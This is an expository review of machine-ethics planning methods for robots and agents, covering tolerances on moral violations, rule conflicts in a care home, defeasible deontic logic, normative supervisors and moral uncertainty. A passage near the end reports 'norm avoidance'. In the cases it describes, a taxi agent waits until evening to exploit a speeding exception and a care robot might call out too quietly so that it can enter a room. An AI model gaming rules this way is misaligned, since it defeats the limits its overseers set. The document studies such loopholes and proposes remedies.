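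A problem is *unrealisable* if no policy satisfies the moral principle. Svegliato and colleagues advise the developer to reconsider the moral implications and then, if it seems safe, extend the model or adjust the ethical context. Prohibitions alone seldom make a problem unrealisable if the robot may wait forever, since a robot that never leaves the hallway jostles nobody. Such a robot satisfies the prohibitions but performs its task very poorly, because it never delivers the blanket.

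### The driving simulations

Svegliato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car in a small city with speed limits of 25, 45 and 75 mph. When the car turns onto a road, it observes whether pedestrian traffic is light (probability 0.8) or heavy (0.2). It then chooses to drive 10 mph under the limit, at the limit or 10 mph over it. A turn takes 5 seconds, each 10 mph of acceleration takes 2 seconds, and waiting anywhere but the destination takes 120 seconds. The reward depends only on time, so the "price of morality" essentially measures delay.

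With no moral principle, the car takes the shortest route at high speed. The forbidden states are "hazardous" ones (high speed on any road) and optionally "inconsiderate" ones (normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic). The duties are smooth operation, which the car neglects by driving slowly in light traffic, and careful operation, which it neglects by driving hazardously or inconsiderately. The tolerance is 3, 6 or 9. The example trajectories are either only "cautious" (normal speed in light traffic, low speed in heavy traffic) or also "proactive" (avoiding highways and the area around the school and college).

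| Constraint | Setting | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | Hazardous | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Forbidden states | Hazardous and inconsiderate | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties | Tolerance 6 | 11.96% | 11.80% | 21.37% |
| Duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Examples | Cautious | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
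| Examples | Cautious and proactive | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

The car loses less task performance on every task as the tolerance rises, because a larger tolerance lets it speed more often. At a tolerance of 9, the car chooses randomly between normal and high speed on its first road if traffic is light, and drives at normal speed if traffic is heavy. On later roads, it drives at normal or low speed, depending on the traffic.

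The cautious examples and the full set of forbidden states raise the cost by the same percentages, presumably because both leave the same best way to drive. Rerouting to avoid highways and crowded places causes the largest increase, 94.43% on the second trip, but adds little to the third, where the alternative route was probably almost as good.

The last row doesn't fit the constraint as Svegliato and colleagues define it. Their definition accepts an action if it matches *any* example, so adding proactive examples to the cautious ones should permit more actions, and the price should fall or stay the same. Instead, it rose on all three tasks. The experiment probably used only examples with both traits, which is a sensible reading of the two rules but doesn't match the formula.

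These figures measure the delay each rule causes but not the harm it prevents, because the model contains no collisions. They therefore can't establish whether a 21% delay is worthwhile.

### Seven experts

Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics, who had experience with MDPs but not ethics, to program the car in two tasks, given in random order. In one task the experts changed the reward, and in the other they specified duties, penalties and a tolerance. Both tasks had the same requirements. On average, the car should drive no more than once either fast in light traffic or at normal speed in heavy traffic, and it should never drive fast in heavy traffic.

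All seven policies made with duties and a tolerance met the requirements, with exactly one expected violation, and were as fast as the requirements allowed. Most of the policies made by changing the reward either broke the requirements or were slower than necessary. Development took an average of 24 minutes using duties and 45 minutes by changing the reward.

The study is small, and its requirements suit the new method. "At most once on average" is already a tolerance in everyday words, so the experts could type it in almost directly. A reward usually can't express it because, as in the blanket example, the best policy jumps from too many violations to too few as the penalty rises. The experts' reward-based policies erred in both directions. A requirement such as "avoid speeding unless the passenger is bleeding" would have been a harder test of the new method. The experts were also given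 their moral requirements and didn't have to choose them. Svegliato and colleagues stress that the method doesn't replace the work of choosing requirements. They recommend that developers keep consulting the people affected and document the limits, for example that a car's rules cover pedestrians but not wildlife.

### Whose interests count

A list of duties implicitly protects some people and omits others. A duty to stay in lane protects other motorists but may do nothing for cyclists or road workers. In *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein ask the designer to name a *moral community*, the set of those whose welfare the system must consider. They call a system *inclusive* if it has a model of every member, *selective* if it has models of only some, and *exclusive* if it has none. Each model lists the states the member can be in and how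 good each state is for that member.

They use these models for three new principles, each with a tolerance $\tau$. Let $\hat V_i(s)$ be how well member $i$ can expect to do now, and $\check V_i^a(s)$ how well after the system takes action $a$. The *Golden Rule* principle limits the loss to each member separately:

$$\hat V_i(s)-\check V_i^{\pi(s)}(s)\le\tau\quad\text{for every } i.$$

The *act utilitarian* principle sums $\check V_i^a(s)$ over all members and permits any action whose total is within $\tau$ of the highest. The *veil of ignorance*, after the philosopher John Rawls, hides selected facts, such as who has right of way. If the system and another member are in the same situation except for those facts, their prospects may differ by at most $\tau$.

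In the test, cars merge from two lanes into one. A car with right of way can let another in or continue, and each car loses one point for every time step before it merges. The table shows the behaviour each tolerance leads to when each lane has two places.

| Principle | No policy exists | Always gives way | Depends on the state | Never gives way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act utilitarian | – | Below 1.80 | 1.80 to 3.80 | 3.80 and above |
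| Golden Rule | – | – | Below 0.48 | 0.48 and above |
| Golden Rule with extra accident risk | Below 0.50 | – | – | 0.50 and above |
| Veil of ignorance, lane hidden | Below 1.69 | – | – | 1.69 and above |

The act utilitarian principle always permits something, since some action always has the highest total. The other principles can make the problem unrealisable, which Nashed and colleagues regard as an advantage because it gives developers a reason to ask whether an autonomous system is the right solution. But in the third row, a developer who gets no policy at a tolerance of 0.49 and raises it to 0.50 gets a car that never gives way. There is no cautious policy in between, so anyone who relaxes a rule until the program produces a policy should check that policy closely.

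The price of morality can also stay the same as the tolerance rises and the policy changes, because it measures only the loss in the worst-affected state. Improvements in other states don't change it.

The principles depend heavily on the model of how the car's actions affect others. When Nashed and colleagues replaced that model with one that treated every effect as equally likely, both the utilitarian and the Golden Rule cars stopped giving way at every tolerance, including zero. The program had no information about whom the car would delay, so it found no action that made anyone worse off. A care robot with a poor model of its effect on residents could pass the same tests and still push past everyone.

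Detailed models also take time to build and to compute with, because the program has to account for how each possible move may change the state of each member. With four members and about 100 states, Nashed and colleagues computed policies in under a second, partly because most state changes had zero probability. Their largest test had 14 cars with over 1,700 states each.

### Randomising over a duty

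With a tolerance of 0.04, the robot takes the lounge route on four trips in ten, although the lounge is no safer on those trips than on the others. If a resident with a bruised arm asked why the robot came through that day, the answer would be that it had picked the route at random.

One defence of the random policy is that, before the trip, every resident faces less risk than if the robot always used the lounge and can expect blankets sooner than if it never did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes a related dispute among contractualists, who hold that the right rules are those nobody could reasonably reject. *Ex ante* contractualists judge a rule by the prospects it gives each person in advance, so they might accept the random policy. *Ex post* contractualists look at how people actually fare under the rule. On their view, the bruised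 resident has a complaint that other people's small savings of time can't outweigh, however many people benefit.

The complaint is stronger if the risk always falls on the same person. The expected total can be 0.04 jostles whether the risk is spread over 40 residents or falls entirely on one woman who sits in the lounge all day. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's principle that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits her. A designer could apply this principle by giving each resident a separate tolerance and adding each tolerance as a linear constraint.

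The robot can often avoid choosing at random by checking the lounge first. Suppose the lounge is crowded 20% of the time, with a 0.4 chance of a jostle, and quiet the other 80%, with a chance of 0.025, so the average is still 0.1. A robot that checks, and uses the lounge only when it is quiet, causes 0.02 expected jostles per trip and takes 2.6 minutes on average. Both figures are lower than under the random policy, and the robot can give a reason for its choice of route. But the linear program would use up the remaining 0.02 of tolerance by sending the robot through the lounge on one in four of the occasions when it is crowded, which cuts the mean time to 2.45 minutes. The tolerance only limits expected harm, so a designer who wants the robot to cause as little harm as it reasonably can has to specify that separately.

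Requiring the robot to take the same action every time it is in the same state would prevent it from choosing at random. In the original example, this leaves only route B and adds another 1.2 minutes per trip. The problem is also no longer an ordinary linear program, because each state now involves a yes-or-no choice between actions.

### Absolute rules and small risks

A total ban has a long philosophical history. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick understood rights as "moral side constraints upon what we may do" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Theory of Rights*, 2022). Such a constraint limits one's own conduct rather than setting a goal for the world at large. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it forbids killing one person even to prevent several other killings. Likewise, a robot under such a constraint may not jostle one resident to stop another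 robot from jostling two.

The main argument against absolute versions of these rules comes from uncertainty. In Huemer (2010), *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, it runs roughly as follows:

1. An absolutist holds that some kinds of action are wrong however much good they would do.
2. Almost every action has some chance of being of that kind.
3. The absolutist must therefore say how likely this has to be before the ban applies.
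4. If any chance above zero is enough, nearly everything is wrong.
5. If only certainty is enough, the ban hardly ever applies.
6. If the ban applies above some limit in between, two acceptable actions can add up to an unacceptable one.

The fourth step is hard to reject, because driving a friend to the airport carries some risk of killing a pedestrian, and any care robot that leaves its charging dock might trip someone. The fifth step would make the rule useless to a robot, whose sensors never give certainty.

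That leaves a limit. An obvious complaint is that any figure looks arbitrary, since nobody can say why the acceptable risk of killing someone should be 0.1% and not 0.2%. The aggregation problem in the sixth step goes deeper. It appears in Jackson and Smith (2006), *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, with a case in which two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. The only way to save each group is to shoot the skier, and the moral theory permits this only if the skier is doing it on purpose. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and each skier has an independent 0.03 chance of being innocent. Each shot is within the limit, but the chance that at least one of the two skiers is innocent is

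$$1-(1-0.03)^2=0.0591,$$

which is over it. The theory then allows each shot and forbids the pair. If the shooter could hit both skiers with one bullet, that single act would be over the limit, although it seems absurd that the number of bullets should matter.

The tolerance in Svegliato and colleagues' method avoids this problem within a single policy because the method adds up the expected breaches from start to finish, so two trips at 0.03 count as 0.06. But somebody has to decide what counts as one policy. A limit of 0.05 per trip allows both trips, while the same limit per day allows only one.

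### Replies to the aggregation problem

An absolutist can apply the limit to whole sequences of actions. Huemer objects that this would forbid almost any criminal justice system, because over millions of trials even very careful courts will almost certainly punish someone innocent. If each juror had to count only the risks from trials on which they had already sat, the required standard of proof would vary between jurors. Robots would have the same difficulty. If each trip carried a 0.001 chance of harm, a robot's cumulative chance of causing harm would pass a 0.05 limit on its 52nd trip, while a new robot of the same model could still use the same corridor.

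Aboodi, Borer and Enoch, in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008), argue instead for a limit on the risk of wronging each individual. Each skier faces a 0.03 risk of wrongful death, so the shooter may fire at both. The problem returns if both risks fall on the same person, and Huemer raises a worse difficulty. He imagines a soldier who can end a war in either of two ways, with a limit of 10% per person. One way has a 10.1% chance of killing one innocent man. The other picks one of ten cities at random and destroys it, killing a million innocent people. No individual in the ten cities faces more than a 10% risk, so the per-person limit forbids the first and permits the second. This is a good reason for a robot to have a limit on expected total harm as well as a limit for each resident.

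Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, answers the charge of arbitrariness by deriving a probability threshold. In his example, a man has tickets to a game but may have promised to help a friend paint her house. Suppose keeping a promise is better than any pleasure and breaking one is worse than any loss. If the chance that he promised is at least 0.5, painting is at least as likely as the game to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some levels. Choosing the game would therefore be irrational on almost any view of risk. Below 0.5, this argument does not rule out the game.

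The result is elegant but gives little protection in practice. If this were the only test, a robot could save a minute by taking a route with a 49% chance of hurting someone. Tarsney also calls his own answer to the aggregation problem intuitively imperfect.

*Threshold deontology*, or moderate deontology, rejects the first step of the argument. It holds that a constraint outweighs ordinary benefits but may be broken when enough is at stake, for example when killing one innocent person would save a thousand. This threshold concerns the size of the benefit, whereas the limit in the skier case concerns the probability of a breach. Huemer favours the moderate view because it treats risk simply. If a breach that is certain to happen has weight $W$, a probability $p$ of a breach has weight $pW$. The weights of two risks then add, and there is no probability limit to cross. If a jostle weighs as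 much as 30 minutes, a 0.1 chance of one weighs 3 minutes, which is exactly what route A saves. In a planner, then, this kind of threshold deontology amounts to a large penalty for violations. Like the penalty for entering the bathroom, it no longer prevents the violation if the value of the task rises far enough.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a way to repair this by capping the benefits. If saving lives can never be worth more than 100 in total and killing an innocent person counts as a harm of 1,000, then no number of lives justifies a certain killing, although a large enough number can justify a risk of up to 10%. A care home could cap the value of any errand at 10 and set the harm of an injury at 1,000. The robot would then never accept more than a 1% risk of injury for an errand, however urgent the staff made it. But extra benefits add almost nothing near the cap,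 so if every errand has the same cap, the robot could value an urgent blanket and an urgent oxygen cylinder almost equally.

Some philosophers doubt that any such calculation can capture a moral constraint. In *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, Tenenbaum looks for an alternative to making constraints depend on probabilities. One reason for doubt, given in the encyclopedia, is that recklessly endangering someone may wrong them even if no harm results. Counting jostles would miss a robot that races through the lounge and happens to hit nobody. The designer can correct this by penalizing dangerous driving as well as collisions.

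The remaining option is to deny the second step by limiting absolute rules to what the agent can be sure about. Some absolutists forbid only intended harm, on the grounds that people know their own intentions. Huemer answers that people may have unconscious intentions, and that someone who means to harm a particular person can still be unsure whether that person is innocent.

A robot's designer has more freedom here because they choose what the rule restricts. The simulated car could satisfy its ban with certainty because the ban covered its own speed, which it chose after observing the traffic. A care home could likewise forbid its robot to move faster than 0.3 metres a second in the lounge, and a working robot could comply on practically every trip. Even at that speed, it will sometimes jostle someone. Whoever sets the limit has to decide how often that may happen, using either a maximum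 acceptable rate of jostling or a penalty for each instance.

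## Conflicts between rules

A robot can almost always obey a speed limit by driving slowly, but other rules can conflict with each other. Suppose the care robot hears a thud from an occupied bathroom. One rule forbids it to enter while someone is inside, unless that person invites it in. Another requires it to reach a person within one minute of a fall. If the resident calls "come in", the conflict is only apparent, because the robot can enter without breaking either rule. If she has fallen and says nothing, the conflict is real, because the robot must break either the privacy rule by entering or the fall rule by staying outside.

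To tell these cases apart, a planner applies every exception and then looks for an action that complies with the rules still in force. The conflict is real only if the planner finds none. A conflict can therefore arise because the robot lacks a suitable action. For example, a robot that can open the door a few centimetres and speak to the resident may avoid the conflict by getting her permission in time.

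### Four responses to a real conflict

Suppose the resident doesn't answer. The robot has called a nurse, who is five minutes away, and it estimates a probability $p$ that the thud was a fall rather than a dropped shampoo bottle.

The designer can rank the rules, as Bremner and colleagues did with Asimov's laws. In such a *lexicographic order*, a lower rule only breaks ties. Developers of self-driving cars use a version called a rulebook, which can leave some rules unranked relative to each other. If the fall rule ranks first, the robot enters whenever $p$ is above zero, because waiting risks breaking that rule and entering does not. It would therefore walk in on residents whenever they dropped a bottle.

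Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Luxembourg, softens the ranking with a tolerance margin $\delta$. If $N(a)$ is the expected number of violations of the higher rule after action $a$, the planner keeps every action with

$$N(a)\le \min_b N(b)+\delta$$

and lets the next rule decide among them. With a margin of 0.1, the robot treats a 5% chance of a fall as a tie, and the privacy rule then keeps it outside. The margin applies afresh at each decision, so these concessions can add up over a day.

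Another response is to weight the violations and minimise the total. If a breach of privacy weighs 5 and a missed fall weighs 50, entering adds 5 to the total and waiting adds an expected $50p$, so the robot enters when $p$ is above 10%. The planner can still avoid trading violations against task performance if it minimises the weighted total before it optimises for the task. But ten breaches of privacy count as much as one resident left on the floor. Alcaraz regards this kind of accumulation as a reason to prefer weights to ranks. That seems right for two rules of similar importance, but doubtful for protecting privacy and responding to falls.

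Someone also has to supply the weights. Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), whose work Alcaraz reviews, write norms in temporal logic and infer their relative importance from demonstrations. If nurses nearly always go in when they hear a thud, their behaviour implies a high weight on the fall rule.

The planner can also choose the plan with the least violation, without explicit weights. If it counts expected breaches, entering scores 1 and waiting scores $p$, the probability that the resident has fallen, so the robot waits unless it is certain of a fall. It could instead measure how long the breaches last. If the robot needs 60 seconds inside, and waiting for the nurse would leave a fallen resident unattended for four minutes past the deadline, the robot enters when $240p$ exceeds 60, or when $p$ is above 25%. Measuring in seconds still weights the rules implicitly, because it treats a second of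 lost privacy as equal to a second on the floor.

Finally, the staff can write an exception that lets the robot enter after a thud if nobody answers within 20 seconds. Entering then breaks no rule, so the real conflict becomes an apparent one.

| Response | 5% chance of a fall | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall rule ranked first | Enter | Enter | Enter |
| Weights of 5 and 50 | Wait | Enter | Enter |
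| Fewest expected breaches | Wait | Wait | Wait |
| Least expected time in breach | Wait | Wait | Enter |
| Exception for a thud and silence | Enter | Enter | Enter |

The exception gives the same answers as the ranking, but the staff chose it for this situation and can explain it to residents beforehand. An exception only covers a conflict that somebody foresaw, so a care home would probably do best to write exceptions for the conflicts it can predict and keep a ranking with a margin for the rest.

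### Defeasible deontic logic

Exceptions soon acquire exceptions of their own, and a long list of "unless" clauses becomes hard to check by eye. *Defeasible deontic logic* keeps each rule separate and records which rule is stronger. A *defeasible rule* holds unless a stronger applicable rule overrides it. Four lines are enough for the bathroom:

$$\begin{aligned}
r_1&:\ \text{occupied}\Rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\neg\text{enter}\\
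r_2&:\ \text{occupied},\ \text{invited}\Rightarrow \mathbf{P}\,\text{enter}\\
r_3&:\ \text{thud},\ \text{silent}\Rightarrow \mathbf{O}\,\text{enter}\\
&\quad r_2>r_1,\qquad r_3>r_1
\end{aligned}$$

$\mathbf{O}$ means "it is obligatory that", $\mathbf{P}$ means "it is permitted that", and $\Rightarrow$ means "normally implies". A program called a theorem prover accepts a conclusion if an applicable rule supports it and every applicable rule for the opposite is weaker than some applicable rule supporting the conclusion.

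When the bathroom is occupied and quiet, only $r_1$ applies and the robot must stay out. If the resident invites it in, $r_2$ overrides $r_1$ and the robot may enter or stay out. After a thud and silence, $r_3$ overrides $r_1$ and the robot must enter. If the designer forgets to write $r_3>r_1$, the program accepts neither obligation, because neither rule is stronger. An engineer can test for missing verdicts like this one, but the robot still needs a fallback action for when one occurs.

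Staff can change the robot's behaviour by adding a rule and a priority, without rewriting $r_1$. In an early paper on supervising learned policies, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues say they chose the logic partly for this reason, and also because it is simple and needs only modest computing time.

### What to do after a breach

The robot also needs rules for situations in which it has already done something wrong. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that these are surprisingly hard to write down. His puzzle concerns a man who ought to help his neighbours, and it carries over to the medicine round:

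1. The robot ought to bring the resident her medicine.
2. It ought to be that, if the robot brings the medicine, it tells her it is coming.
3. If the robot doesn't bring the medicine, it ought not to tell her it is coming.
4. The robot doesn't bring the medicine.

In the standard logic of obligation, these statements lead to a contradiction, even though they seem consistent. Let $m$ stand for bringing the medicine and $t$ for telling her. Then $\mathbf{O}m$ and $\mathbf{O}(m\rightarrow t)$ imply $\mathbf{O}t$, while $\neg m$ and $\neg m\rightarrow\mathbf{O}\neg t$ imply $\mathbf{O}\neg t$. The robot ought to tell her and ought not to tell her, which the standard logic rules out. Rewriting $\mathbf{O}(m\rightarrow t)$ as $m\rightarrow\mathbf{O}t$ removes the contradiction, but in ordinary logic $m\rightarrow\mathbf{O}t$ already follows from $\neg m$, so the statement would add nothing.

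The problem comes from mixing what the robot should do if all goes well with what it should do once something has gone wrong. A planner that considers only the ideal case would announce a delivery that isn't coming, and the resident might wait for it instead of ringing for a nurse. The third statement is a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, a duty that arises because another has been broken. Without such duties, a robot that has entered an occupied bathroom by mistake has no moral basis for choosing between leaving at once and staying to restock the towels, because every plan from there includes a breach.

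A contrary-to-duty obligation applies once a rule has been broken and, unlike an exception, does not excuse the breach. For example, "If you are in an occupied bathroom, leave at once and tell the staff" specifies what the robot must do after entering, but the entry still counts as a breach. If a designer mistook this for an exception and wrote "you may be inside if you leave at once", the robot would be allowed to make short visits.

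Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, use as benchmark problems exceptions, rules about time, and contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply when another rule has been broken. They train agents to minimise penalties for violations instead of maximising rewards for compliance. An agent that has already incurred one penalty can still avoid the next, so it has an incentive to remedy the violation.

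### Supervising a learned policy

A neural network that has learned a task by trial and error has no list of rules to edit. In *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies*, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues (2022) therefore add a separate *normative supervisor* and leave the learned policy unchanged. At each step, the supervisor translates the current state and the applicable norms into defeasible deontic logic, and a theorem prover derives what the agent must and must not do. The supervisor removes the actions that violate the norms, and the agent takes the remaining action that the policy ranks highest. Staff can change the norms by editing the rules, without retraining the policy.

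Neufeld and colleagues also want the supervisor to handle situations in which every action is illegal. Alcaraz points out that the policy has learned to predict rewards but not violations, so in those situations it gives no indication of which action will lead to more of them. The filter can also approve a legal action that makes a violation unavoidable later, as the ethical governor does when it lets the robot into the fire escape passage.

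One remedy is to use the supervisor during training. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance*, Neufeld (2022) uses the theorem prover to determine when to punish the agent, and treats avoiding violations as a separate objective from the task. Neufeld reports that the method works whatever the size of the punishment. If that holds generally, it avoids the sensitivity to size that makes ordinary penalties fragile.

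Alcaraz's thesis builds on this research and adds a way for several parties to argue about exceptions. In its main example, an autonomous taxi is banned from stopping in the road. The taxi company's model contains the argument that taxis may stop for customers, and the law enforcement model contains counterarguments, such as that a parking space is nearby. A program accepts the arguments that no remaining argument attacks, rejects the arguments that the accepted ones attack, and repeats until nothing changes. If a parking space is nearby, the program rejects the company's argument and the ban applies. If two arguments attack each other and a ranking of the parties doesn't decide between them, the program treats the ban as lifted.

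During training, the program checks the result of each action and reports any violations. The taxi learns to estimate the future reward and the future number of violations for every action, a design that Alcaraz takes from Neufeld. It narrows its options to the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the highest expected reward. In a worked example, stopping for a customer at once would bring a reward of 100 and driving at 70 km/h would bring 80, but each breaks a rule. The taxi therefore drives to the parking space at 50 km/h, for a reward of 60, instead of at 30 km/h, for a reward of 40.

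Alcaraz trained the taxi for two million steps on a 10×10 grid. It scored 77, and the best possible score without a violation was 79. In a variant with no penalty for time spent before picking up the passenger, the taxi reached the maximum of 140.5 without a violation, but it used the unwelcome strategy of waiting until evening, when an exception for running late allowed it to speed.

Alcaraz uses the term *norm avoidance* for cases where an agent brings about an exception to a rule to escape the rule. In an earlier study, Neufeld and colleagues forbade a Pac-Man agent to eat ghosts except in self-defence when it was next to an orange one. Eating ghosts earned points, so the agent had an incentive to seek out orange ghosts. Similarly, a care robot that is allowed to enter a room when nobody answers could learn to call out too quietly to be heard.

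The thesis proposes to track whether the agent itself triggered the exception, and to prioritise avoiding that behaviour over completing the task. Alcaraz compared three versions of this remedy with ordinary reward maximisation in six tiny environments with no randomness. Reward maximisation gave the desired behaviour in one environment, while the three versions gave it in four, five and six. The versions that did best also need a list of the agent's legitimate goals, because an agent sometimes triggers an exception for a good reason, as when a tram runs late because it waited for extra passengers at a crowded stop. The six hand-built cases illustrate the idea, but they don't show that it would work in a building full of people.

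### Rules that people change

Residents will also change their minds about what the robot may do. *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms* (Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus, 2026) gives the example of Karli, who tells a software agent not to share her medical records. After she marries, she says it may tell her husband what prescriptions she takes. Later she has children and says it must share her health conditions with them. She never withdraws the original ban, so the agent has to work out how much of it still applies.

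Their program stores each statement with the behaviour it covers, the context in which it applies, its verdict and when Karli made it. For behaviour she hasn't mentioned, the designer chooses one of two default assumptions. *Prohibitive closure* forbids anything the program can't prove permissible, which suits private information. *Permissive closure* allows anything the program can't prove impermissible, which suits ordinary acts such as walking or sitting.

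Under prohibitive closure, an action is permissible if an applicable permission covers it and no prohibition defeats that permission. A prohibition that covers every action the permission covers defeats it only if the prohibition is the later of the two. A prohibition that covers only some of those actions defeats the permission for those it covers, regardless of which rule came first.

| Karli's statements | Result |
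|---|---|
| "Do not share my medical records", then "You may tell my husband my prescriptions" | The agent may tell her husband her prescriptions and nothing else |
| "You must share my health conditions with my children", then "Do not share my medical records" | The agent may not share anything, even with her children |
| "You may share my medical records" and "Do not tell my husband my prescriptions", in either order | The agent may share the records, but may not tell her husband her prescriptions |
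| "You may share my medical records" and "Do not upset my husband", in either order | The agent may share the records unless doing so would upset her husband |

Olson and colleagues prove that these rules never make the same action both permissible and impermissible in the same context. The rules are cautious, because a permission that overlaps a prohibition holds only if it was stated later and falls entirely within the prohibition. They can also produce results the speaker didn't intend. Karli may only mean to repeat herself when she says "remember, don't share my medical records", but the program would treat this as a new and broader prohibition and cancel the permissions she gave for her husband and children.

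Olson and colleagues use norms to constrain plans that the agent has already chosen, so they reduce every obligation to a permission. Karli's instruction about her children allows the agent to answer if they ask, but never prompts it to contact them. Likewise, an instruction to call a nurse if she falls would allow the agent to call but wouldn't prompt it to do so.

Olson and colleagues tested the method by building SocialBot, which chats with people in Microsoft Teams. Users tell it their preferences and who may know them, and other users ask about those preferences. The team ran 1,536 synthetic dialogues that combined preferences, instructions and questions in every arrangement they considered. In one, Plato says he likes juice and soda, tells SocialBot not to share his drink preferences with Socrates, and then says it may share his preferences about juice. Socrates asks what Plato likes,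 and the correct answer is that SocialBot can't say. SocialBot answered all 1,536 questions correctly.

This is good evidence that the program carries out its rules, including the translation from simple English, but weaker evidence that the rules match what people mean. The researchers supplied the correct answers themselves, and many listeners would take Plato's remark about juice as an exception for Socrates too. The experiment also covered only one kind of action, sharing preferences. The method handles one person's wishes at a time, so it can't settle a dispute in which Karli wants her prescriptions kept private and her husband wants to be told about them.

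### When moral theories disagree

Whole moral theories can also conflict. In *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*, Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues (2025) extend the MDP to hold several theories at once, each with its own way of scoring what happens. They object to maximising expected utility, the usual method, because it puts every outcome on one numerical scale, with no agreed way to set the numbers. If an injury scores −10 and a death −100, ten injuries are as bad as one death, which few people would accept.

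Their alternative adapts the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's *hypothetical retrospection*, which judges a decision by imagining how it would look after each possible outcome, given what one could have known beforehand. The planner works in four steps:

1. It searches for policies that no other policy beats, meaning that no alternative is at least as good under every theory and better under one.
2. For each of these policies, it lists every course of events the policy could lead to, with its probability.
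3. It looks for objections to each course of events. An objection arises under a theory if another policy could have led to something better *and* the theory favoured that other policy in advance. A higher-ranked theory that prefers the chosen policy blocks the objection.
4. It adds up the probabilities of the outcomes that face objections and picks the policy with the lowest total, called its *non-acceptability*.

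Bad luck alone therefore doesn't count against a policy. If a company tries to develop a life-saving drug and fails, the attempt isn't objectionable, because it was the better choice when the company made it.

The test case is a dilemma about Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. In the simple version, his next supply arrives in two hours and he has a 0.6 chance of dying in each hour he waits, so his chance of surviving is 0.4² = 0.16. If he steals, there is a 0.6 chance that both live, a 0.15 chance that only Hal dies, a 0.15 chance that only Carla dies, and a 0.1 chance that both die. With each death scored as −10, the expected utility is −8.4 for waiting and −5 for stealing, so a utilitarian planner steals.

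Kolker and colleagues then add an absolute ban on stealing and rank it equally with utilitarianism. Waiting faces a utilitarian objection whenever Hal dies, so its non-acceptability is 0.84. Stealing breaks the ban in every outcome, so its non-acceptability is 1.0 and the planner chooses to wait. If utilitarianism ranks higher than the ban, it blocks the objections to stealing and the planner steals.

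The 0.84 would be the same if each death scored −1,000, because the result depends on how likely an objection is, not how serious it is. This avoids comparing deaths with thefts on a common scale, but it favors whichever theory's objections depend less on luck. In the bathroom example, with privacy and welfare ranked equally, entering is certain to face a privacy objection and waiting faces a welfare objection with probability $p$, so the robot would wait at the door even if a fall were 90% likely. The utilitarian theory still uses expected utility to decide which policy was better in advance.

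A larger version of the story produced the opposite result. It covers 200 minutes in ten-minute steps. Hal has a 0.6 chance of dying in each step without insulin, and he may be caught on the way to Carla's house. With Hal's and Carla's welfare ranked equally, the planner chose stealing, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. Adding the ban raised this to 0.237 but did not change the choice. The ban probably had less influence because Hal usually dies or is caught before he finds any insulin, and a failed attempt breaks no law. Ranking Carla's welfare first made Hal wait. The result therefore depends on both the ranking and how finely the designer divides up the events.

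Kolker and colleagues allow only policies that always take the same action in the same state at the same time, partly because they doubt that random choices are acceptable in ethics. A designer can also set a budget for the non-moral task, so that the robot finishes its errand instead of doing good deeds indefinitely. Within that budget, their planner returns the least objectionable policy even when every option breaks a rule, whereas Svegliato and colleagues' method may return no policy.

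The larger insulin problem had only 286 combinations of state and time, and the planner solved it in under a tenth of a second on a laptop. But the planner compares possible courses of events across policies, and their number can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Kolker and colleagues recommend the current algorithm only for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny.

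## Rules that depend on the person's condition

A care robot often has to consider the condition of the person speaking as well as what they say, whereas a software agent can follow Karli's instruction not to share her medical records without checking her condition. For example, a resident with diabetes might ask for a snack at three in the afternoon when her diet plan allows food only at mealtimes. Normally the robot should explain this and bring nothing, but if her blood sugar is low, it should bring her an approved snack and tell the nurse.

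This example comes from *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues, 2026), which gives nine rules for a robot that helps diabetic patients in a rehabilitation centre. Some of the others depend on emotion or consent. The robot may serve a different approved dish to a patient who is particularly distressed, and it may share a patient's training data with an authorised person only if the patient has consented.

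None of the nine rules mentions the *capacity to decide*, the ability to understand a choice and weigh its consequences. A robot that offers medicine needs a rule that does. If a resident understands what she is refusing, the robot should accept her refusal, and if she doesn't, it should fetch someone who can assess her. Capacity is hard to infer from general signs of confusion, because a person who has lost track of the date may still understand why she doesn't want a sleeping pill.

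### Three ways to represent a person's state

A designer can make the person's state a variable in the planner's model. *Too Cool for School*, by Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, does this for a robot in a children's hospital. The robot has to tell a boy called Tom that he is missing class, but his roommate John may be asleep. The planner reads a sensor variable for whether John is sleeping. If he is, it sets another variable, the social context, to "silent". The action "ask aloud" requires a context that is not silent, and "beep and show a message" requires a silent one, so the planner reaches the same goal with a different plan when John is asleep.

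A person's state can also create a goal in this system. When the sensors detect Tom in his bedroom during class, the planner infers that he is skipping school and adds the goal of informing him.

Tomic and colleagues ran the planner on a small wheeled robot in two trials, one with a sleeping roommate and one without, and it chose the right message each time. The experimenter typed in the sensor values, so the trials didn't test whether a robot can tell when a child is asleep.

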